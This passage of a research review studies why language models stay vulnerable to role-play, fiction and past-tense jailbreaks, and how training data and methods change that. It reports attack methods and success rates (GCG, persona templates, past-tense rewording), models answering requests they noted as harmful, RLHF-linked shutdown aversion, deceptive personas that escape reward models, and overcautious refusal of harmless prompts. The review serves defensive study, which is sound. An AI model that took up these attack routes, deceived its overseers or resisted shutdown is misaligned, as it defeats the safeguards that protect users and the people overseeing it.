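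The likely reason is that Tülu 3's safety data included about 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set, and the replacement had none. Those examples seem to have affected how models responded to similar test prompts more than how they responded to templates that people had written and shared online, many of which use personas. Even so, changing the data altered the pattern on human-written templates more than changing the post-training seed did. A correlation also doesn't measure how often models refuse, so we can't conclude that the new data left models equally vulnerable to those templates.

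This result suggests that comparisons of training methods can mislead if one model's data happen to resemble the test prompts. That model may look more resistant to role-play in general when it has only learned the style of one benchmark.

### Removing the examples that weaken safety

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to find the training examples responsible for lost safety. For each example in Tülu 3's SFT data, they computed a compressed version of its gradient, the change it would make to a model's weights. They compared these gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest in direction to those of the unsafe answers, and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

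One study trained four models on the full data, on SafeTulu and on data with a random 20% removed, using three seeds each. Its main attack, GCG, adds a computed string of characters to a harmful request. Its other attack, ActorBreaker, leads up to the request over several turns.

| Model | GCG: full data | GCG: random removal | GCG: SafeTulu | ActorBreaker: full data | ActorBreaker: SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
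| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% | 42.7% | 39.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% | 47.0% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 41.7% | 37.7% |

Removing the chosen examples lowered attack success for every model, and scores on other tasks mostly held steady. The gains against ActorBreaker were smaller and less certain. Removing more data didn't keep helping. For Llama 3.2 1B, GCG succeeded 30.3% of the time with 20% of the data removed but 39.0% with 40% removed, slightly higher than with the full data.

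Within some collections, the filter tended to remove failed attempts to run code, simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems. The researchers suggest that direct answers to easy tasks may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, though they stress that these patterns don't establish a cause. The filter also removed 39% of the WildJailbreak examples and 41% of those from WildGuard's training set, about twice the overall share. Tülu 3 probably learned from these examples to refuse disguised requests, so SafeTulu could in principle be worse at resisting personas, but Reddy and colleagues didn't test any.

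The experiment involved no preference training, but it showed that SFT data with no obvious harmful content can change a model's vulnerability by 5 to 11 points. A comparison of two preference-trained models therefore also needs to match their earlier training data.

The data a model was trained on earlier can also affect how much DPO reduces refusals. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued training separate copies of a partly pretrained 1B model on 500 million tokens of different text. They then gave each copy identical SFT and DPO, using 60,000 general preference pairs and three seeds. After SFT, a copy that had finished pretraining on ordinary web text and one that had finished on text about safety refused plain harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered refusals by 32.2 points in the first and 24.0 in the second. The spread between seeds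 was under one point, so this is good evidence that general preference training can reduce refusals, at least in a small model. It also shows that models with similar refusal rates before DPO can have different rates afterwards.

### An experiment that could settle the cause

To show that preference training shifted a weakness to role-play framings, researchers would need to compare models trained on the same data, repeat the training with several seeds and test several framings. Existing studies suggest a workable design for such an experiment.

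They could start with three pretraining runs on the same text, which are publicly available at 1B parameters, and give each the same SFT. From every resulting model they would train three versions on one fixed set of prompts and answer pairs:

- DPO, with a judge choosing the more helpful answer.
- DPO on the same pairs, with a judge choosing the less harmful answer.
- More SFT, imitating the answers that the helpfulness judge chose.

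The SFT version shows how much of the effect comes from further training on those answers, without comparisons. The two DPO versions differ only in which answer in each pair is marked as preferred. With two seeds for every version, this takes 18 training runs, and saving checkpoints during each run would show the effect of more steps.

Researchers should present each test request plainly, in a persona, in a story, as a hypothetical, and inside a wrapper of similar length with no role-play. Each framing needs many templates because the most effective template differs between runs. Harmless requests in the same templates would show whether models also refuse safe requests. Researchers should score harmful content as well as refusals, and have people check a sample from every stage and framing.

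The main result would be the extra loss of refusal under a framing. If $\ell$ is the log-odds of refusal, this is

$$\big(\ell_{\text{framed, before}} - \ell_{\text{framed, after}}\big) - \big(\ell_{\text{plain, before}} - \ell_{\text{plain, after}}\big)$$

This measure is zero if training weakens all refusals equally and positive if training weakens refusals of requests framed as role-play more. Like the framing gap, it has to be read alongside the refusal rates before and after training.

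The researchers should also say in advance what would count against their hypothesis. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a plan for comparing reinforcement learning with SFT on mathematics, does this well. It counts a difference only if the difference exceeds twice the spread between seeds and has the same direction on a separate, harder test. For role-play, the separate test could use framings that nobody looked at while designing the training.

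Three outcomes would mean different things:

- If framed refusals fall equally after helpfulness DPO and extra SFT, the answers are the likely cause, not the preference objective.
- If they fall under the helpfulness judge and rise under the harmlessness judge, the effect depends on what the comparisons reward.
- If they fall even under the harmlessness judge while plain refusals rise, preference training for safety has itself moved the weakness into role-play.

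Chang and colleagues' figures suggest that, with six models per version, the margin of error for a difference between two versions would be about 2.5 points if the peculiarities of each pretraining run cancel out, and about 5 if they don't. That is enough to detect a fall like Tülu 3's 19 to 25 points under personas, but not a change of one or two points. Results for a single framing with few templates would be noisier. Repeating the pretraining takes much more computation for larger models. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 hours on an A100 processor for each run at 7B parameters, so experiments at that size would probably have to vary only the later stages.

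## Putting role-play and fiction into the safety training data

The mismatched generalization account holds that role-play gets past a model's safety training because that training contained few harmful requests framed as role-play or fiction. If so, adding such requests should fix the problem. In experiments, this mostly works for framings that resemble the added data. For unfamiliar framings, the result depends on whether the data also include harmless requests in the same framings as the harmful ones. Without those, a model can learn to refuse the framing itself, which blocks harmless fiction and gives little protection against a new persona.

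Most of these experiments use SFT, so they say more about the data than about the preference objective.

### WildJailbreak's four kinds of prompt

WildJailbreak, the training set released with *WildTeaming at Scale*, has about 262,000 prompts with answers, in four parts. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests and 50,050 plain harmless ones that resemble them, for instance by using an alarming word innocently. Language models then rewrote the plain prompts with tactics that real users had tried on chatbots, producing 82,728 framed harmful requests and 78,706 framed harmless ones. "Framed" here covers more than role-play, since the tactics also included humor and disclaimers.

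The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full version used 50,000 examples of each kind. They tested the models on direct requests from HarmBench, on new framed prompts made the same way as the training data, and on "Do Anything Now" persona templates from another source. An attack counted as successful only if a classifier found the requested harmful material in the answer, so a harmless reply in character didn't count.

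| Safety data added | Direct attacks succeed | Framed attacks succeed | Persona templates succeed | Harmless direct prompts refused | Harmless framed prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Framed harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
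| Framed harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Plain and framed harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Training on plain harmful requests nearly eliminated successful direct attacks but left more than half of framed attacks working, as mismatched generalization predicts. Training on plain data of both kinds widened the difference between framed and direct attack success from about 12 percentage points to about 56. Framed attacks also became less successful, so the weakness did not shift into framings. The difference grew because the training reduced the success of direct attacks far more.

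The plain harmless prompts reduced refusals of harmless direct prompts from 10.4% to 6.4%. The plain data had left the model vulnerable to framed attacks, and the framed harmful requests cut the success rate of those attacks to 1.0%. By themselves, though, the framed harmful requests let 32.1% of direct attacks succeed, so the model was now weaker against undisguised requests. They also made it refuse more than half of harmless framed prompts.

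The framed harmless prompts cut those refusals from 54.8% to 2.8%, as intended. Most surprisingly, they also cut the success rate of the unfamiliar persona templates from 44.3% to 16.0%, although none of them trains the model to refuse. In the models that also had plain data, adding both kinds of harmless prompt cut persona success from 36.7% to 14.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but persona success fell by a large amount in both comparisons.

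The model with all four parts lost little general ability. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 74.6%, compared with 75.9% for the model without safety data. In a separate test of how much safety data is needed, 2,000 examples made a clear difference, but the researchers needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, to get satisfactory answers more than 95% of the time.

### Recognizing the frame or reading the request

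A likely reason for the persona result is that the harmless prompts kept the model from relying on style alone. If every framed prompt in the training data is harmful, a model can get them all right by refusing anything written in that style. But if half are harmless, refusing them all is wrong half the time, so the model has to use the request to tell them apart. A model that has learned to do this can sometimes identify the request inside a frame it has never seen.

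Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) used the same idea for Qwen3Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe prompts and answers. Its training data pair unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones, so that the classifier doesn't treat an ordinary verb as a sign of danger.

Testing harmless requests in familiar frames and harmful requests in new frames can show whether a model has learned to recognize harmful requests or has only memorized the frames. A model that has only memorized the frames will refuse the harmless requests and comply with the harmful ones. The model trained only on framed harmful requests failed both tests. A low attack success rate on familiar frames can't show which a model has learned. Even putting new harmful requests in those frames is a weaker test, because a model can pass it by memorizing the frames.

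*WildTeaming at Scale* gives a second example of memorizing in its comparison with older public safety data, which included "Do Anything Now" templates from the same collection as the test. Training on that data cut the success rate of persona templates from 66.0% to 27.3%, but framed attacks from WildJailbreak still worked 67.7% of the time and direct attacks 66.0%. Testing only with the famous templates would have made the model look much safer.

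The researchers blame the poor direct result on the older data having come from preference pairs. Chehbouni and colleagues had found that even the preferred answer in such pairs can be bad. If the researchers are right, this comparison varied the quality of the answers as well as the framings.

### A change of tense

Even a simple framing can escape safety training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. The reworded requests included no persona, story, or instruction to drop the model's rules.

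With GPT-4o, direct requests succeeded 1% of the time, while a single reworded attempt succeeded 57% of the time. When each request was reworded 20 times, at least one attempt succeeded for 88% of requests, but the 57% is the fairer comparison with the 1%. With 20 attempts, success rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B. These figures use GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama 3 70B as a stricter judge, the 20-attempt rates fell to 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude.

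Questions about the future were less effective, at 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat history as more innocent. If the first explanation is right, this is another case of missing examples, and hypothetical framings could be less effective than historical ones. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

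Developers seem to have been patching particular attacks. According to the Llama judge, an older attack using computed strings of characters from earlier work succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with GPT-4o. Past-tense questions, which were not yet a known attack, succeeded on 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with GPT-4o, so the newer model was no better protected against them, and possibly worse.

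To see whether examples would close the gap, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense questions drawn from 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations from roughly 900 to 19,000.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attacks succeed | Borderline harmless requests refused |
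|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack, but the models trained on the mixtures that stopped it also refused at least 22% of borderline harmless requests. The 2% mixture was a better compromise than it may look, because Llama 3 8B, as Meta released it, let through a similar share of the attacks (27%) and refused 19% of the harmless requests.

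The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on new requests with a familiar framing, so it may have learned to refuse a certain kind of question about the past. Harmless questions about history could check this, but the borderline requests they used matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense. They also didn't test whether the protection spread to other framings.

The results for OpenAI's o1 models suggest that missing training examples don't explain every failure. These models reason before they answer, yet past-tense questions still succeeded on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview. In successful cases, the summary of the reasoning often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the request concerned history. The answers were less specific than those of earlier models, and some would have been of little use to an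 attacker.

### Giving the same answer with and without the frame

Instead of writing refusals for framed requests, a developer can reuse the answer that the model already gives to the plain version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They sampled an answer $y$ from the original model given the plain request, then trained the model to give that answer to the framed request by minimizing

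$$-\log \pi(y \mid x_{\text{framed}}), \qquad y \sim \pi_{0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{plain}})$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training. A second version works on the model's internal activations. It penalizes differences between the activations for the framed and plain prompts, at the positions where both prompts end in the same text.

The training requests came from HarmBench and were framed as role-play or in other ways. The researchers kept only the requests that the model refused in plain form but answered in framed form, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, training the model to match its output on the plain request cut attack success on one set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, 5.7% of attacks still worked after output training and 38.1% after activation training.

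Output training gave stronger protection than activation training, but it also made the model less helpful. The model with output training answered 75.5% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 88.3% for the one with activation training. Irpan and colleagues chose the settings that best balanced safety and helpfulness on validation data, and some other settings gave up less helpfulness for a smaller gain in safety. They also left out the harmless examples that developers normally add. Including them would probably have reduced the loss of helpfulness.

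They also tried preference training directly against framings, using DPO to favor the model's answer to the plain request over its answer to the framed one. This often reduced attack success at least as much as output training did, but it also reduced helpfulness more. So DPO, which weakened Tülu 3's refusals under personas, can also strengthen refusals of framed requests.

It is less clear how well these results carry over to new framings, because the tests mixed wrappers from training with unfamiliar ones, and the average rates can't distinguish memorized wrappers from learning that transfers. The method also depends on the model behaving well without the frame, since a model that answers harmful requests when asked plainly would learn to answer them in other framings too. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) mentions later work in which consistency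 training reduced drift between personas, and other work in which it made existing misalignment worse.

### Checking the draft answer

A disguise can hide a request's purpose, but an answer that would help someone do harm has to contain the harmful material. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) build on this observation in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*. Their models first write a short summary of the answer they would give, then check it against a safety policy, and only then answer or refuse. The user sees only the final answer or refusal.

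The 80,426 training examples come from WildJailbreak's four kinds of prompt and from three automated attack methods. To test whether the method needs examples of each attack, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the WildJailbreak examples alone. The table compares this model with one trained by ordinary SFT on WildJailbreak, using a classifier that detects harmful content.

| Attack | Original model | Ordinary SFT, WildJailbreak | Answer-then-check, WildJailbreak only | Answer-then-check, all data |
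|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction nested in fiction | 28.8% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Rewriting within invented scenarios | 73.8% | 24.3% | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Automated search over prompts | 73.5% | 52.1% | 21.1% | 9.9% |
| Misrepresented purpose | 27.8% | 19.8% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| Variants of human-written templates | 62.9% | 0.6% | 24.9% | 4.2% |

No version was trained on the first three attacks, so those rows show how well the training transfers to unfamiliar attacks. Answer-then-check did better than ordinary SFT on all three, with about a quarter as many examples (63,000 against 262,000). This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than a list of frames. In another experiment, training on 500 examples gave results comparable to training on the full set, and 500 examples can't have covered many frames.

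The last row is the exception, although the paper says that the WildJailbreak-only version beat ordinary SFT on every method. Attacks using templates succeeded 24.9% of the time against answer-then-check and 0.6% against ordinary SFT. The result matters for role-play because these templates often give the model a persona. Some of the failures may be classifier errors, since Cao and colleagues examined the full version's failures on these templates and found harmless answers marked as unsafe. In their example, the model plays a pirate and answers a request for sabotage with vague talk of winds and sails. They don't say how much of the 24.9% came from such errors.

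Drafting an answer first seems to help more than reasoning about safety alone. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same prompts to reason over the policy without drafting an answer. According to a different classifier, two kinds of attack succeeded 15.3% and 4.5% of the time against that version, compared with 10.2% and 3.2% against the answer-then-check version. Under the harder of the two attacks, the answer-then-check model still wrote a harmful summary and judged it safe in 8% of cases.

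Reinforcement learning improved the results further. On harmful prompts, it rewarded the model for a safe summary and a safe answer, and on harmless ones it also rewarded not refusing. The average success rate of harmful prompts, plain and disguised, was 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B with SFT and 0.7% with reinforcement learning, as measured by the classifier that had supplied the training reward. A separate model that scores how harmful each answer is gave 8.5% and 1.7%. Since both measured a large drop, it is unlikely that the model had only learned to score well on one classifier.

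### Training against an attacker that adapts

A fixed set of framings, however large, leaves out the ones that people invent later. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* instead has one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker disguises harmful requests and makes harmless ones look suspicious. It scores when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

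The paper proves that a perfect defender would come out of this game if it reached equilibrium, the point where neither side can gain by changing strategy. Suppose the reward $r$ is negative for a harmful answer and zero for a bare refusal. The defender can always refuse, so the value of the game, $v$, is at least zero. At equilibrium, no prompt lets the attacker push the reward below that value, so for every prompt $x$

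$$r(x, \pi_D^{*}(x)) \ge v \ge 0$$

where $\pi_D^{*}$ is the defender's strategy. This would cover any persona or story, including new ones. But "safe" here means safe according to the reward model, and real training doesn't reach equilibrium.

The practical results for Qwen 2.5 14B are mixed. The comparison below is with a defender trained on fixed attacks. Both models had extra SFT to preserve their conversational quality.

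| Qwen 2.5 14B | WildJailbreak attacks succeed | Persona templates succeed | Harmless framed prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 10.6% | 3.1% |

Both methods halved the success of persona templates. Self-play had no advantage there, but it did better against WildJailbreak's more varied disguises. Without the extra SFT, self-play cut persona success to 4.0%, compared with 12.2% for fixed attacks, but both models' AlpacaEval win rates fell from 36.9% to between 21% and 23%.

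### Training a safe character

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, tried to protect a model from role-play framings by training it to take on the role of a kind, honest fictional character. They described the character and had a larger model answer personality and values questionnaires as that character. They also turned the questions into everyday situations and added 240 refusals in the character's voice. The control was standard SFT on the same amount of text, made up of ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests.

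The refused requests seem to have been plain questions, which would make the persona templates in the test new to the models.

| Model | Persona templates succeed: original | Ordinary SFT | Safe role | Harmless prompts fully answered: ordinary SFT | Safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 24.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 30.1% | 13.7% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.7% | 26.2% | 27.0% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
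| LRC-4B | 70.3% | 59.7% | 48.4% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 61.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% | 26.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 7.2% | 1.3% | 7.2% | 56.8% | 66.4% |

The safe role transferred to persona templates better than ordinary SFT did in three of the four base models. It did worse in the two finished chat models, and in Qwen3 it made no difference to persona templates. Pang and colleagues suggest that a chat model already has a settled character, which the new one has to displace. The method is therefore useful only to developers who apply it early.

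Without the everyday situations, Gemma fully answered only 9.6% of harmless prompts. Even with them, the safe-role models refused or only partly answered a third to two-thirds of harmless prompts. The researchers didn't test harmless role-play, an important omission for a method that gives a model a lasting character of its own.

### The cost to harmless fiction

A model can resist role-play attacks by refusing harmless role-play too, as Claude v1.3 did when it failed to answer a harmless question inside two persona templates. In an extreme case from the self-play paper's comparisons, training against disturbances to the model's internal activations stopped nearly all attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

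WildJailbreak's harmless framed prompts allow a rough comparison of several methods, although the studies used different judges.

| Model and training | Harmless framed prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, framed harmful examples only | 54.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, all four parts of WildJailbreak | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, self-play without hidden reasoning | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, self-play with hidden reasoning | 6.4% |
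| Llama 3.1 8B, STAIR-DPO | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer-then-check | 0.8% |

STAIR-DPO combines preference training for safety with step-by-step reasoning. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, it stopped almost every attack that used human-written templates, but it refused 36% of harmless direct prompts, including one about how to "kill the lights" in a room. Answer-then-check let slightly more of those attacks through but refused only 3% of the same prompts. A model can therefore block most of these attacks without often refusing harmless requests. The two self-play results suggest that letting a model reason before it answers can make a large difference.

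These figures probably understate how much this training hinders writers. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts imitate jailbreaks, and few novelists write prompts like that. The requests under the disguise are also clearly harmless, whereas a crime novelist may need the model to describe a murder. The tests count refusals, so a model that drops its character and writes a flat, cautious paragraph still passes.

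Consistency training teaches a model to ignore the fictional frame, but a novelist needs the model to write within it. Irpan and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.5 Flash turned down harmful role-play either by refusing outright or by staying in character without giving useful help. Activation consistency training produced more of the second kind of response than output consistency training did. A writer who wants a poisoner's confession could use that kind of response, which would have the voice and the motive but no working recipe. A test that counts only refusals doesn't measure whether a model can write such a confession.

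## The argument that training a good character makes its opposite easier to evoke

The experiments so far trace models' vulnerability to role-play back to particular flaws in training, such as data that lacked certain framings or a judge that didn't rate harmlessness. A more general argument is that the more precisely training specifies a helpful and honest assistant, the more easily a prompt can evoke its opposite. If so, even well-chosen harmlessness data could make a model more exploitable through personas.

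This is the strongest theoretical case that more preference training does harm. Its formal version depends on how likely the bad character is before any prompting, and on how strongly each sentence of a prompt favors that character. Safety training lowers the initial likelihood. One preliminary measurement suggests that it also makes each sentence favor the bad character more strongly, but two other studies found no such change.

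### Why a good character might bring its opposite with it

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) gave the argument its popular name. In Nintendo's games, Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of the good-natured Luigi. Nardo claims that after developers train a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to make the model show the exact opposite.

The post treats a language model as a simulator of the authors and characters behind its training text. At each point, the model's prediction is a weighted mix of what every character that fits the text so far would write, and new text changes the weights. A description of an honest assistant raises the weight of honest assistants, or "luigis", but it also fits characters who are only pretending to be honest, or "waluigis".

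Nardo gives three reasons for expecting waluigis, and describes them as one explanation put in different ways:

- Rules tend to appear near violations. If a forum bans discussion of pink elephants, its users have probably been discussing pink elephants.
- An opposite is cheap to specify. To describe a polite, honest character, one needs complicated concepts such as politeness and deceit, plus a simple setting for each. Once the concepts are in place, reversing the settings takes very little extra information.
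- Stories pair heroes with villains. A reader who meets the kind, dog-loving couple in *101 Dalmatians* can guess that someone like Cruella De Vil is coming.

The points about rules and stories explain why *describing* a good character in a prompt might evoke a bad one. They apply less clearly to preference training, which changes the model's weights directly and doesn't need to describe anyone. The point that a character is easy to reverse once it has been specified could apply to both, but a pretrained model has already learned what politeness and deceit are, so reversing these traits should be easy before safety training too.

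West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that training a model to behave well sharpens its distinction between good and bad, because knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad. Once the model represents that distinction separately from everything else, an attacker may be able to reverse it without disturbing the model's other abilities. They apply this argument to edits of a model's internal state, persona prompts, and a second model that rewrites the first one's answers.

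West and Aydin's article is an opinion piece, and its argument applies most directly to editing a model's activations. If good and bad behavior differ by a consistent direction in those activations, adding or subtracting that direction can change the behavior. A person writing a prompt cannot edit activations directly. For persona prompts, they rely on the formal work discussed below.

Ackles and Whitson (2026) argue in *Blind Compliance*, from a close reading of one jailbreak, that training models to seek approval makes them vulnerable to persona attacks that exploit this tendency. Because the eagerness to please belongs to the good character itself, the argument does not depend on a hidden opposite character. It is closer to the competing-objectives explanation, and it implies that harm comes mainly from training that rewards pleasing answers.

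### What RLHF does to a character that pretends

Nardo claims that RLHF may be making chatbots worse and will fail to remove deceptive waluigis, characters that only pretend to be good. An openly hostile character gives bad answers during training, so the model becomes less likely to play it. A deceptive character gives the same answers as a sincere one, so the reward model gives both the same score.

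Suppose a model starts as a mix of characters, with 90% sincere, 5% openly hostile and 5% pretending. If training removes the openly hostile characters, the rest rescale to 94.7% sincere and 5.3% pretending. The total share of bad characters falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the ratio of sincere characters to pretenders stays at 18 to 1. In this example, RLHF could miss a deceptive character without making it easier to evoke. One commenter on the post raised a similar objection, asking what would strengthen pretenders relative to sincere characters during training.

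As evidence, Nardo quotes a summary of *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues. According to the summary, models expressed a preference not to be shut down and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs, among other worrying traits. Most of these traits generally increased with both model size and the number of RLHF steps.

This is evidence that more RLHF can strengthen behaviors developers don't want, but it is weaker evidence for the Waluigi effect. In the Perez dataset, the model answers questions about whether it would say a given statement, so a higher score can simply mean that training changed the assistant's default character. To test the effect, researchers would need to check whether the opposite character became easier to bring out as the default character improved.

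Nardo's other main evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes turned rude or hostile during conversations in early 2023. In the examples Nardo cites from another post, the chatbot never became friendly again. Nardo proposes that a polite reply fits both a luigi and a waluigi, but one hostile reply rules out the luigi for good, so long conversations should end with the waluigi.

Commenters found a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose the luigi always gives reply A, the waluigi gives A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of 50%. Every A doubles the odds in favor of the luigi, so the chance of ever seeing a B is only 50%.

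The conjecture partly holds if the model's memory is limited. If the model can consider only the last ten replies, the waluigi's weight can't fall below 1 in 1,025. The chance of a B then settles at about 1 in 2,050 per reply, so a B will eventually appear, but typically after a very long run of As. Nardo accepted that a collapse into a waluigi isn't inevitable.

The Bing examples are weak evidence about RLHF because they came from a list of the chatbot's failures, and a commenter mentioned speculation that its model had received little or no RLHF.

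### The argument as a formula

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the idea of a blend of characters into a set of theorems called behavior expectation bounds. They write the model's probability for a whole text $s$ as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P(s) = a\,P_-(s) + (1-a)\,P_+(s)$$

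The weight $a$ is the ill-behaved component's share before any prompt. A prompt changes that share according to how much better it fits one component than the other. Let $b$ be the average amount by which each sentence favors the ill-behaved component, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. After $n$ sentences, the log-odds of the ill-behaved component are roughly

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} + nb$$

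This is a straight line. Safety training can lower its starting point by making $a$ smaller, but it may also make the line steeper by raising $b$. The value of $b$ depends on how distinguishable the components are. If the well-behaved component would almost never produce a certain sentence but the ill-behaved one often would, that sentence is strong evidence for the ill-behaved one.

The components reach even odds after $\log\frac{1-a}{a}\,/\,b$ sentences. The paper's main theorem concerns a stricter condition. It scores behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assumes that the ill-behaved component averages no more than some negative score $\gamma$ whatever text came before. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with length

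$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\log\frac{1}{a} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The table works out both lengths for three imaginary models, with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Starting weight $a$ | Strength per sentence $b$ | Sentences to even odds | Sentences in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| One in a million | 1 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| One in a million | 4 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Cutting $a$ from 1% to one in a million triples the number of sentences needed for even odds, as long as $b$ stays the same. If training also raises $b$ from 1 to 4, fewer sentences are needed than before. By this measure, training helps if it raises $\log\frac{1-a}{a}$ by a larger factor than it raises $b$, and harms if it raises $b$ by the larger factor.

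Short prompts can give the opposite result from long ones. The next table shows how the ill-behaved component's weight in the same three models changes as the prompt grows.

| Sentences | Before: $a$ = 1%, $b$ = 1 | After: $a$ = one in a million, $b$ = 1 | After: $a$ = one in a million, $b$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.002% | 14% |
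| 5 | 60% | 0.015% | 99.8% |

With a prompt of one sentence or none, both trained models look far safer than the original. At five sentences, the one with the higher $b$ is much worse. If a plain request is like a short prompt and a detailed persona is like a long one, then training has actually moved that model's weakness into role-play, since it refuses more direct requests but fewer framed ones. The formula shows that such a shift is possible, but the values of $a$ and $b$ have to come from real models.

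Wolf and colleagues also calculate how much some common defenses help. A fixed opening instruction to behave well lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Choosing the best of $N$ answers adds only $\log N / b$ sentences. For 16 answers, the number Anthropic used for rejection sampling in 2022, that is 2.8 sentences when $b$ is 1 and 0.7 when $b$ is 4.

In a conversation, the model's own good replies become part of the text and count against the ill-behaved component, so the user needs more text in total to evoke bad behaviour than in a single message. This goes against the idea that a long conversation drifts towards a waluigi by itself, and fits the view of the commenters who treated each polite reply as evidence for the luigi.

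### Whether training makes each sentence more powerful

Wolf and colleagues tried to estimate $a$ and $b$ for Llama 2 13B, comparing the base model with Meta's chat model, which had received RLHF. Because a real model's components can't be examined separately, they fine-tuned copies to make undesirable statements, on either agreeableness or immigration, as stand-ins for the ill-behaved component. They then measured how fast the original model's predictions approached the stand-in's as both processed more of the stand-in's text.

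The estimate of $b$ was about five times as high for the chat model as for the base model on both behaviors. With a fivefold increase in $b$, if a model began with $a$ at 1%, training would have to cut $a$ to about one in ten billion just to keep the same number of sentences needed to reach even odds.

But the two models received their prompts in different formats. The chat model's sentences were separated by the markers that set off a user's turn, while the base model's were separated by a full stop and a line break, because the markers have no special meaning for it. The stand-ins also differed to match these formats, so some of the fivefold difference could come from the format. The estimates also rest on only ten sampled texts per condition and on a formula that gives only an upper limit. The researchers call the result preliminary and leave the effect of RLHF as an open conjecture.

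Their behavioral results give less support to the idea that RLHF did harm. The base model began giving bad answers after a single sentence, while the chat model still gave only good ones. The chat model switched to bad answers abruptly after about three sentences, whereas the base model had declined gradually. RLHF therefore made this model harder to misdirect with a very short prompt, and the experiment doesn't show that it made the model easier to misdirect with a longer one.

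Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, give better evidence about change during training, because they followed Anthropic's models through it. They studied how the chance of a harmful answer grows as a certain kind of long prompt gets longer. It followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer})\big] = C\,n^{-k} + K$$

Here $n$ measures the prompt's length, and a larger value on the left means a harmful answer is less likely. $C$ mainly sets the starting point, $k$ sets how quickly protection against harmful answers weakens as the prompt grows, and $K$ is a constant.

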